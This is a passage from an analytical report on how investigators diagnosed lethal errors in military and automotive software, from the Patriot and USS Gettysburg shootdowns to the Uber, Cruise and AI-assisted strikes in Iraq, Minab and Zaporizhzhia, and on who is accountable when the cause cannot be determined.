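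A much more recent inquiry concerns the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 22 December 2024 as the jet was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The Navy released its findings a year later. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" contacts, and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing.

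The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the causes. The ship's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment, and those on duty did not know it was not working. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been dropping out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had equipment trouble. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command emphasises the lack of joint training and the failure of colleagues to challenge a mistaken decision. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the commanding officer's decision to fire, given the information he had.

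People made this decision using faulty equipment, so investigators could ask the crew what they had seen and believed. The inquiry also identified a software problem. Naval officers told The War Zone that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the system that links a warship's sensors and weapons. Once engineers knew about the fault, they could look for it on every ship that had the software, without waiting for another ship to shoot down an aircraft. An army could do the same with the surviving drones after the tractor strike, if it knew what to look for.

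### Ding's case against the design process

Most of these inquiries concentrated on what happened once the equipment was in service. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this starting point is too late. He traces software-related military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software, sometimes decades before the accident. He cites research on military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions were made during concept development.

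Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" method, in which developers settle the requirements first and then design, build and test the software in order. The people who will operate it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this causes accidents, since developers produce confusing displays, fail to anticipate how crews will use the system, and leave known problems uncorrected because it is too late to redesign anything.

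He supports this with three accidents and one success. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, although an engineer who had served on warships had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. Operators had to compare successive readings and calculate the change themselves during combat.

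People still disagree about why the crew made this mistake, even though Aegis's measurements were recorded. Ding describes two explanations. Someone may have misread falling distances as falling altitudes. Or Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number, so that crew members who looked up the old number saw the altitude of a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Better displays could have addressed both possibilities, so the exact cause again matters less for the repair. The 153-page official report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never to RCA, the company that developed the system.

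Ding's account of the Patriot goes back to a software contract awarded in 1985. He notes that crews and pilots knew about the IFF problems long before 2003, and that testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The third accident was the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's touch-screen steering system let crew at several stations take control, and nobody was sure who had it. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists. When it later surveyed crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

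The software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul was the successful case. Its developers had worked with users from early on, testing and revising it as they went. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours.

Ding sets his theory against Perrow's view that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. He argues that an accident was not an unforeseeable combination of events if people knew about the fault and had time to fix it. This argument is persuasive for the Patriot's IFF problems but less so for the F/A-18, and Ding accepts that the false missile track fits Perrow's theory better. The track appeared because several Patriot radars close together were following the same aircraft and their signals interfered. The order to ready the launchers then had an effect the officer who gave it did not intend.

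The four cases show that early design decisions contributed to accidents, but they don't show how much the waterfall method raises the risk. To measure that, Ding would need to compare accident rates across many systems developed with and without that method, including waterfall systems that never had a serious accident. The Kabul software ran for 17 days and fired no weapons, and Ding cautions that its benefits were limited to one mission.

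Dhahran fits neither theory well. Ding uses it as an example of an accident that was not inevitable, since engineers understood the problem and had already written a correction. But the Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict in response to experience in the field, which is close to the rapid revision he recommends. According to Skeel, one such modification stopped the clock errors from cancelling. Feedback from Israeli users then revealed the problem. Frequent revision can both create faults and expose them, so its value depends on how well developers test each change.

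Ding's approach could still help an inquiry into an opaque model. Investigators who cannot tell what the drone's model responded to can read the contract, the list of training pictures and the minutes of meetings. They may find that nobody asked what farmers in the region carry on their trailers. That would be a serious omission, worth correcting before the drone flies again. But finding the omission would not show that it caused the strike, because a model trained on many pictures of farm trailers might have made the same error in response to the soil.

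### The Uber death in Tempe

Inquiries into self-driving cars are more relevant to the drone, because these cars also use learned models to recognise what is around them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

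The car had recorded what its software detected, so the NTSB could reconstruct the last seconds in detail. Radar first picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The table shows how the software then interpreted the readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
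|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | other | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | none, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever its label for her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly lost the best evidence that she was crossing the road, her steady sideways movement. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

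The software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for a second. Uber had programmed this delay to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to respond to real ones, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated the collision 20 times with that system on, and the car avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of the simulations.

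The NTSB could explain why the software kept mispredicting Herzberg's path and why the car braked too late. It traced both failures to rules that people had written around the recognition system. Uber was able to change those rules, and it removed the one-second delay and allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The inquiry did not explain why the software labeled the same woman a vehicle, then something else, then a bicycle. The software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is one reason it did not predict that she would cross, but this does not show which features of the lidar readings produced each label. The bicycle's frame, the bags hanging from it, or the changing angle as the car approached may have affected the labels. Investigators would have had to alter the recorded data and rerun the original software to find out.

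Uber did replay the scene with revised software, and told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before impact, early enough to brake. This was evidence that the company had fixed this failure, though it came from the company's own simulation. The test doesn't explain what caused the old version's error, and success on one scene is weak evidence of success on others. The new version might still misidentify somebody pushing a pram or a wheelchair.

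The drone's log could help investigators in the same way. Suppose its model labeled the tractor a truck in 40 pictures, then a launcher in only the last three. Engineers could then require the launcher label to persist for, say, 20 pictures before the drone attacks. That rule would have saved this driver, whatever in the pictures had caused the error, but it would not save a driver whose tractor the model labeled a launcher in every picture.

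### The Cruise collision and the school buses

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. The two firms published their findings in January 2024 and identified two important errors. First, the car's software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact. It was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is often sensible, so the car pulled over. Second, the software briefly detected the woman's legs in images from a camera on the car's left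 side, but did not classify or track them, so it had no record of a person under the car.

As in Tempe, the investigators could follow an error from one part of the software to the next. They could identify the error that made the car move, and Cruise responded by recalling 950 cars and changing the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The published findings do not trace the failure to classify the woman's legs to anything inside a model. A lack of training examples is a reasonable guess, since few training pictures can have shown a person's legs sticking out from under the car itself.

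The recordings did not immediately reach the people who needed them. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators omitted the dragging, although the company had video of it. Recordings help outsiders only if they can obtain them, and in this case the company responsible for the car held them.

In a more recent case, investigators had many errors to study instead of one. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating Waymo's driverless cars after video showed one passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported similar violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The company announced a recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The violations that continued after the update suggest that the engineers had not found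 the whole cause, or had found only one of several. Waymo could discover within weeks that the update had not solved the problem because its cars encounter school buses every day. An army whose drone encounters a tractor carrying pipes once in 1,000 engagements could believe for years that a failed repair had worked.

### What made diagnosis possible

In every case, investigators established roughly what had happened. They differed in how far they could explain it.

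| Case | What failed | Why it failed | What changed or was recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | conversion of clock time | fully explained from the code | corrected software |
| Tornado, 2003 | missile criteria, IFF and procedures | criteria explained; IFF fault only probable | IFF warnings and checks |
| F/A-18, 2003 | false track in automatic mode | radar interference probable; seeker's choice inferred | closer control over firing |
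| Lohatla, 2007 | gun mechanism | broken part, according to press reports | unclear from public accounts |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF, data link and crew decision | software faults and poor coordination | software fixes and training |
| Tempe, 2018 | recognition, path prediction and braking | written rules explained; changing labels not | new rules and revised software |
| Cruise, 2023 | collision detection and tracking | sequence explained; missed legs not | car stays still after such collisions |

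Investigators could explain the Dhahran failure in the most depth because they had access to the code. They could calculate the error to a fraction of a second and confirm that the correction removed it. Code was less useful in the friendly-fire cases, which depended heavily on equipment that had failed intermittently and on what people knew, such as whether an officer understood that "ready" meant "fire".

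Investigators could not fully read the cars' software, but logs of its labels and predictions let them separate a recognition error from the mistakes that followed it. Those later mistakes came from written rules, and changing the rules was often enough to prevent a similar accident. This weakens the claim that errors in opaque software cannot be fixed. The drone may have fewer rules to fix, because its decision to attack depends on the label itself. A car that misidentifies a pedestrian can still avoid her if it recognises that something is in the way, but other software in the drone has less chance to prevent the harm from a wrong label.

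Independent investigators also found things that the organisations involved had missed or left out. The British board examined the Patriot's criteria as well as the Tornado's faulty IFF, and Skeel, who had no official role, found why the clock errors had not cancelled out. The NTSB was also independent, but it did not explain Uber's recognition errors. Its Tempe inquiry suggests that a good investigation can end without replaying altered inputs when investigators have already found simpler causes to correct.

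The greatest difference between these cases and the tractor strike may be how much physical evidence survived. The cars survived their collisions. The Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg fired missiles, but the computers and crews that had identified the targets stayed behind, and the Tornado carried a recorder. A tractor has no flight recorder, and the drone may destroy its own picture of the scene. Of the weapons in these inquiries, the interceptor that hit the F/A-18 was the most like the drone, because its seeker found the aircraft without a person choosing it and was then destroyed. Investigators had to rely on how such seekers normally work to infer why it homed in on that aircraft.

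## What investigators could establish about AI in recent strikes

Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns and the self-driving-car accidents knew which computer to examine. After recent strikes in which AI may have helped choose the target, investigators have often been unable to establish even that. Before they can ask why a model erred, they have to show that a model produced some output about the target, that this output influenced the strike, and that the output was wrong.

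The most detailed technical evidence about these strikes comes from a drone that apparently chose its own target. Most of the strikes instead involved decision-support systems, with people approving the targets. Those cases should have been easier to explain, because investigators had witnesses to question.

### Two official answers about a death in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike, in al-Qaim in western Iraq, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away.

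Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, described how AI had contributed. According to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, she said machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes that night. The algorithms came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and looked for objects such as rocket launchers in satellite pictures and other data. Moore said Maven found possible targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI.

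The Pentagon acknowledged in 2025 that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified him as al-Rawi. A US general had already sent his family a condolence letter, without explaining how the strike came about.

In 2026 Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had been the source of the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

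Airwars says these answers appear to contradict each other, but both could be true. It has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none explored the technology behind the choice of target. Reviewers who never look for AI will find no indication of it even if someone used it, so the first answer is very weak evidence that AI played no part.

If each target's file had included a modest record of every model detection that had drawn attention to the target, with the picture, label, time and model version, CENTCOM could have looked up the parked car and seen whether Maven had flagged it. Even a bare list of the strikes Moore had in mind would have resolved the second answer.

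Airwars reports that the US agency that analyses satellite imagery has since begun putting a standard notice on intelligence products generated with AI. The notice helps an investigator only if staff copy it into the target file when they use the product. Otherwise, the next person to open the file sees a location and a description with no sign of where they came from.

Proof that Maven had flagged the car would not show that Maven caused al-Rawi's death. If the car belonged to a militia, the model was right and the death was incidental, like the death of the farmer in the field next to a real launcher. If analysts had been following the car for days, they might have ordered the strike without Maven. An investigator would need to know what the analysts believed before they saw Maven's output, so the record has to show when they received each piece of information.

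Missing records also prevent an army from learning by comparing strikes. Suppose it carries out 1,000 strikes with AI and 1,000 without, and 20 of the AI-assisted strikes and 10 of the others kill a civilian by mistake. If the army mislabels 30 percent of the strikes in each group, it will count 17 such strikes with AI and 13 without. The apparent difference is four instead of ten, and the army would need about six times as many strikes to detect it reliably.

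### Error rates for a system but not for a strike

Published figures for Maven's accuracy can't supply the information missing in the al-Qaim case. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Airwars says this can happen in deserts like that of western Iraq.

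These errors are common, so Maven's engineers should have plenty to study. But the 60 percent accuracy figure may count launchers that Maven missed as well as harmless objects it flagged, so it doesn't mean that 40 percent of flagged objects were harmless. Analysts also discard some of the wrong labels. To estimate the chance that Maven had mislabelled a particular car, an investigator would need to know how often flagged cars in similar terrain turned out to be harmless after analysts had checked them.

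Military Times also describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021, although its confidence was 90 percent. An Air Force general attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

In Gaza, Israel's military used a decision-support system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants based on apparent links to armed groups. At one point it had marked 37,000 people. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 percent had been marked wrongly. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

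If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but nobody could tell from that figure who they were. The sample check also relied on the staff's own intelligence, so if that intelligence wrongly described a man as a fighter, they would have counted Lavender's marking of him as correct.

As with the Patriot crews who trusted their computer, human approval may give investigators little evidence. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

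### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 deaths, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Early Iranian reports gave a death toll of 168, which the local prosecutor revised to 156 in April.

The missiles were Tomahawks, which are not autonomous weapons. A Tomahawk flies to a location people chose beforehand, and these reached the building at that location. The error was about what the building was. This resembles the case in which intelligence staff wrongly report that enemy troops have taken over a farm, and the drone then correctly strikes a vehicle in the yard.

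President Trump at first blamed Iran, but video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring naval base pointed to the United States, the only country in the war known to use the missile. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had determined that US forces were responsible, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. CENTCOM officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data. The building had once been part of the naval base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike, it had its own entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

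Investigators considered early on whether AI was to blame. Officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a human mistake was more probable. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the US military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound had probably been on a list the military had been compiling for decades.

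In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. According to The New Indian Express's (2026) account of that report, satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade, and an analyst noted some of them in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Several further reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders did not correct the listing.

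The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, explains how such a note could get lost. At least two intelligence databases were not linked to the main one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement was years behind schedule.

Bloomberg's sources also said the reviewers had been short of time and staff. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had only days to assess them. CENTCOM had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the Minab site before the strike.

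The officials' criticism of AI concerned the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Planners used it to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. According to Zee News, which also relays Bloomberg's report, some CENTCOM personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

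### What Maven contributed

In all the accounts of Minab, the wrong information came from a database that people had failed to update. Bloomberg's sources blamed "overreliance" on Maven, but that is also something people did, so they don't really contradict those who blamed people. The accounts differ over whether Maven made the database error harder to catch.

None of these accounts describes a model misclassifying an image of the school as a barracks. If Maven received a record that classified the site as military and passed it on unchanged, its behaviour needs no special explanation, and rerunning the software would only reproduce the recommendation. Investigators would learn more from the contract, the user manual and the training course, which should show whether staff had good reason to expect the software to check for old data. Palantir later added such a check, which suggests that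 it was feasible, but not that the earlier version was supposed to perform it.

CNN's reporting complicates the claim that the staff lacked a warning. Cohen's article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings, which two sources attributed to "expediency". If that is right, another warning from Maven might not have saved the school. Bloomberg's sources and CNN's may have been describing different people, some of whom trusted the software while others overruled it.

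People also made this kind of mistake before AI was available. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. As with Minab, military planners assumed that someone else had verified the site. An outdated target record is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI contributed.

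To measure Maven's contribution, investigators would have to work out what planners would have done without it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, again from Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school site for attack on the first day. If the site was already on CENTCOM's list, as Albergotti's sources thought likely, Maven didn't discover it. But it may have moved the site up the list, or allowed planners to approve so many targets that they had no time to look closely at this one. Investigators could test the first possibility by comparing the site's priority before and after Maven processed the list. The second is harder to test because they would have to estimate how many outdated entries a slower review would have caught.

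Accounts also conflict about the role of Anthropic's Claude, which the military used within Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Barnes and colleagues, Claude works with other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. The Vals AI tests, in which several models marked the same school as a target, cannot settle the question because, as IBTimes UK notes, they did not establish that any of those models was involved in the strike.

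### An explanation that remains secret

The Pentagon may already know most of what happened at Minab. A source told CNN that officials understood within days how the mistake came about, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). But Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. Most of the failures in the leaked accounts are ordinary ones that investigators can find by reading records and questioning staff. Secrecy has been the main obstacle for everyone outside the Pentagon, and it would still be an obstacle if people could fully understand how every program involved worked.

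Secrecy also limited what the military itself could learn. The US normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, and in the third, DIA analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered this stage for Minab. CENTCOM had also given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders who were still bombing Iran might have used them to avoid similar mistakes. But a US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years.

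The general in charge of that inquiry submitted a report in April. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the US midterm elections, and according to EconoTimes it still had no release date on 23 October. CENTCOM's commander had publicly gone no further than saying that preliminary findings "correlated" the strike with US forces.

Without an official account, other governments have to argue from press reports. On 24 November an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that the United States had used Maven and Claude on the day of the strike to identify targets and supply coordinates. According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), he relied on published reports. His statement therefore adds no independent evidence about what the software did.

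The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran investigated from outside. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. It interviewed 73 people, studied satellite pictures and videos, and applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. In September it concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes its finding that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission accused the United States of acting recklessly despite knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

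The mission could reach these conclusions without knowing what Maven did because it relied on things anyone could have checked before the strike, such as the wall around the school, the murals and the playground. How such a finding bears on criminal and state responsibility is a separate question. The State Department said it gives the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon repeated that its own investigation was continuing.

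### Autonomous drones in Libya and Zaporizhzhia

Investigators of a possible autonomous strike have to establish whether the weapon chose its own target. A UN panel of experts raised this question in a 2021 report on Libya. It said forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator.

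Kargu-2 drones can operate autonomously or under an operator's direction. Many people took the panel's account as the first known case of an autonomous weapon hunting human beings, but the panel did not show which way the drones were working in any particular attack. It also didn't identify anyone killed by a drone operating autonomously. The tractor driver's family could face the same difficulty if the army used one type of drone both with and without a pilot. They could find every piece of the wreckage and still not know whether a person or a model had chosen the tractor.

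Investigators learned much more in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the debris. They concluded that people had chosen the gas station but the drone was to select the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. If they are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon.

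Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports why the Ukrainians suspected that nobody was flying the drone. It had no antenna, and neither it nor the others in its group of about six transmitted any radio signal. That makes a pilot with a radio link very unlikely, but it also fits an older kind of drone that flies to programmed coordinates. Its camera and small Nvidia computer don't settle the matter either, because the drone carried pictures of the terrain to help it stay on course and would have needed a camera and a computer for that alone.

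The contents of the computer are better evidence. Its makers had not encrypted it, so according to Ukrainian officials, investigators could see the terrain pictures and examine code showing which kinds of objects, including propane tanks, the drone had learned to recognise and attack. A drone that only flies to coordinates would not need such a list. The Ukrainians could answer the question that investigators of the al-Qaim strike could not, because the record was inside the weapon and survived.

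These findings come from one side in the war, and outsiders have been able to check only part of them. Officials showed reporters the largely intact debris of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained its Jetson Orin computer, but this does not establish what their software did. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. To verify the rest, independent experts would need a copy of the stored files and evidence of which drone the files came from.

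Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely right, it doesn't explain the crash. A list of target types shows what the makers wanted the model to recognise, but not what the model responded to in its camera pictures or whether it had found any target before the drone hit the wall. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone had trained in virtual reality. Simulated gas stations may have lacked details of the real one, but so far no evidence connects that to the crash.

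Hitting a wall may also be a different kind of error from choosing the wrong target. The drone may have correctly recognised a propane tank behind the wall but flown too low to get over the wall. Wind may have pushed it off course, or part of its steering may have failed. It may also have mistaken something on or near the wall for a tank. Only the last is a recognition error like the tractor strike, and more training pictures of tanks would not prevent the others.

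To tell whether the drone misread the scene or steered badly, investigators would need its last pictures and a log of the matching labels and steering commands. If the log showed a steady "propane tank" label on a real tank while the drone descended into the wall, the fault was probably in steering or obstacle avoidance. If the label was on part of the wall, the model had misread the scene. The published accounts mention stored terrain pictures and code, but no recording of the final approach.

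Finding the cause of the crash would explain only part of why these three people died. Local air-defence officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones on gas stations and military recruitment centres. A drone that worked perfectly might have hit a propane tank at a city gas station, and could easily have killed more people. Whoever sent the drone there had already decided to attack a place where civilians were likely to be.

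Ukraine may still be able to test the model itself. Several of the drones failed to explode, and if one of them holds a working copy of the model, engineers could photograph the wall from the direction of the approach and run the model on the pictures, with and without parts of the scene covered. They would have to confirm that the surviving drone carried the same version as the one that crashed, since Russia was still experimenting and may have changed the model between attacks. Neither Kramer nor Meduza mentions such a test, and no inquiry into a self-driving car appears to have done one.

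## Who is accountable when the cause of a lethal error is unknown

If the Ukrainian account is right, whoever sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia is responsible for the deaths there, regardless of why it hit the wall. The officer who launched the drone over farmland, by contrast, was looking for rocket launchers, which he could lawfully attack, but the drone killed a man on a tractor. Accountability is a duty to explain what happened and to bear the consequences, in law, discipline or compensation. Who is accountable for the driver's death may depend on why the model labelled his tractor a launcher.

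### Four possible causes of the tractor strike

Suppose investigators discover that the training pictures included hardly any farm vehicles. The engineers who chose the pictures would have to explain the omission. The officials who approved the drone would too, because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. If these officials knew about the omission and said nothing, they could face discipline or criminal charges. If the omission was an honest mistake, the army might have a claim against the contractor, but probably nobody would go to prison.

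If the officials had approved the drone only for open desert and the officer launched it over farmland anyway, he would be the obvious person to hold accountable, because he would have broken a rule meant to prevent such deaths. Kwik and Van Engers favour this kind of condition because a commander can follow it without understanding the model.

A technician might have skipped the camera's last inspection, leaving dust on the lens that blurred the picture. She would probably face discipline, and the superior who certified the drone as fit to fly might too. Her carelessness contributed to a death, but she didn't intend to harm anyone.

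Finally, enemy soldiers might have stuck a patterned panel on the trailer so that the army would waste drones on it. They would then bear most of the blame, because they deliberately exposed the driver to attack, though the army might still have to explain why it had not expected the trick. Or the enemy might have contributed unintentionally, by disguising its launchers as tractors carrying pipes. If the army then trained its drone on pictures of those launchers, the enemy could hardly have foreseen that a real farmer would die.

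### When nobody can tell which it was

Now suppose that all four problems existed, but the drone destroyed its last pictures, so nobody can tell which problem caused the error. Investigators assume for simplicity that only one did, and estimate a 40 percent chance that it was the training gap, 25 percent for the launch over farmland, 20 percent for the dusty lens and 15 percent for the enemy's panel.

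A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The contractor, the officer and the technician can each show that something else probably did. A criminal court requires much stronger proof, so a criminal case against any of them would be even weaker. Yet there is an 85 percent chance that one of their three failings caused the harm. A claim against the army as a whole could therefore succeed where three separate claims fail, provided the army is legally responsible for its contractor's work.

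The causes may also have combined. A dusty lens might mislead only a model that had seen few tractors, in which case fixing either problem would have saved the driver. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the international lawyer Marta Bo (2025) emphasises such links between human and machine errors and argues that the law should look at errors of the whole system of people and machines instead of isolated components.

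Even a well-explained error may not lead to a prosecution. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Drake, 2021) describes how the gunship took off early without a list of protected buildings, lost its video feed and followed coordinates to an empty field. The crew then chose a building that resembled the intended target, and their superiors confirmed it without checking their own list. Military investigators attributed the attack to a chain of human errors, equipment failures and procedural mistakes for which no one person was responsible. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none of them.

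### War crimes and command responsibility

A war crime is a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a court can punish an individual. According to *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), the person must have acted "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty appears to set a higher standard, because the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events".

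At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the officer could expect any single flight to end without a wrongful strike. A general who orders 30,000 engagements can be 95 percent sure that at least one will end in one. But a general can be just as sure that some shells will go astray in a long artillery campaign, and the law does not generally treat that knowledge as an intention to kill civilians.

Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without justification. An officer who had read reports of drones attacking tractors, but launched one over a farm anyway and killed a tractor driver, might meet this standard. Prosecutors would still have trouble if the cause of the error was unknown. The officer knew that the model confused tractors with launchers, but a dusty lens he knew nothing about may have caused the death. The UN mission's finding of recklessness at Minab did not depend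 on what Maven did, so it avoided this problem.

Opacity can also make it hard to prove what someone intended. Kwik and Van Engers discuss Michael Coscia, an American trader convicted of manipulating prices with false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program to do this. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders on its own, the evidence of intent would have been much weaker. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could shield designers and users by keeping them ignorant.

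Command responsibility covers superiors who failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It applies if the commander knew about the crimes or should have known, so carelessness may be enough. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako proposes using this standard against commanders who deploy a weapon with foreseeable, serious defects. But he acknowledges that the doctrine was designed for commanders and human subordinates.

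A drone cannot form an intention, so it cannot commit the crime that command responsibility requires. A colonel could be liable for ignoring an officer's repeated reckless launches. But if no officer committed a crime, the colonel is not liable under this doctrine, even if a more careful colonel would have grounded the drone.

### State responsibility

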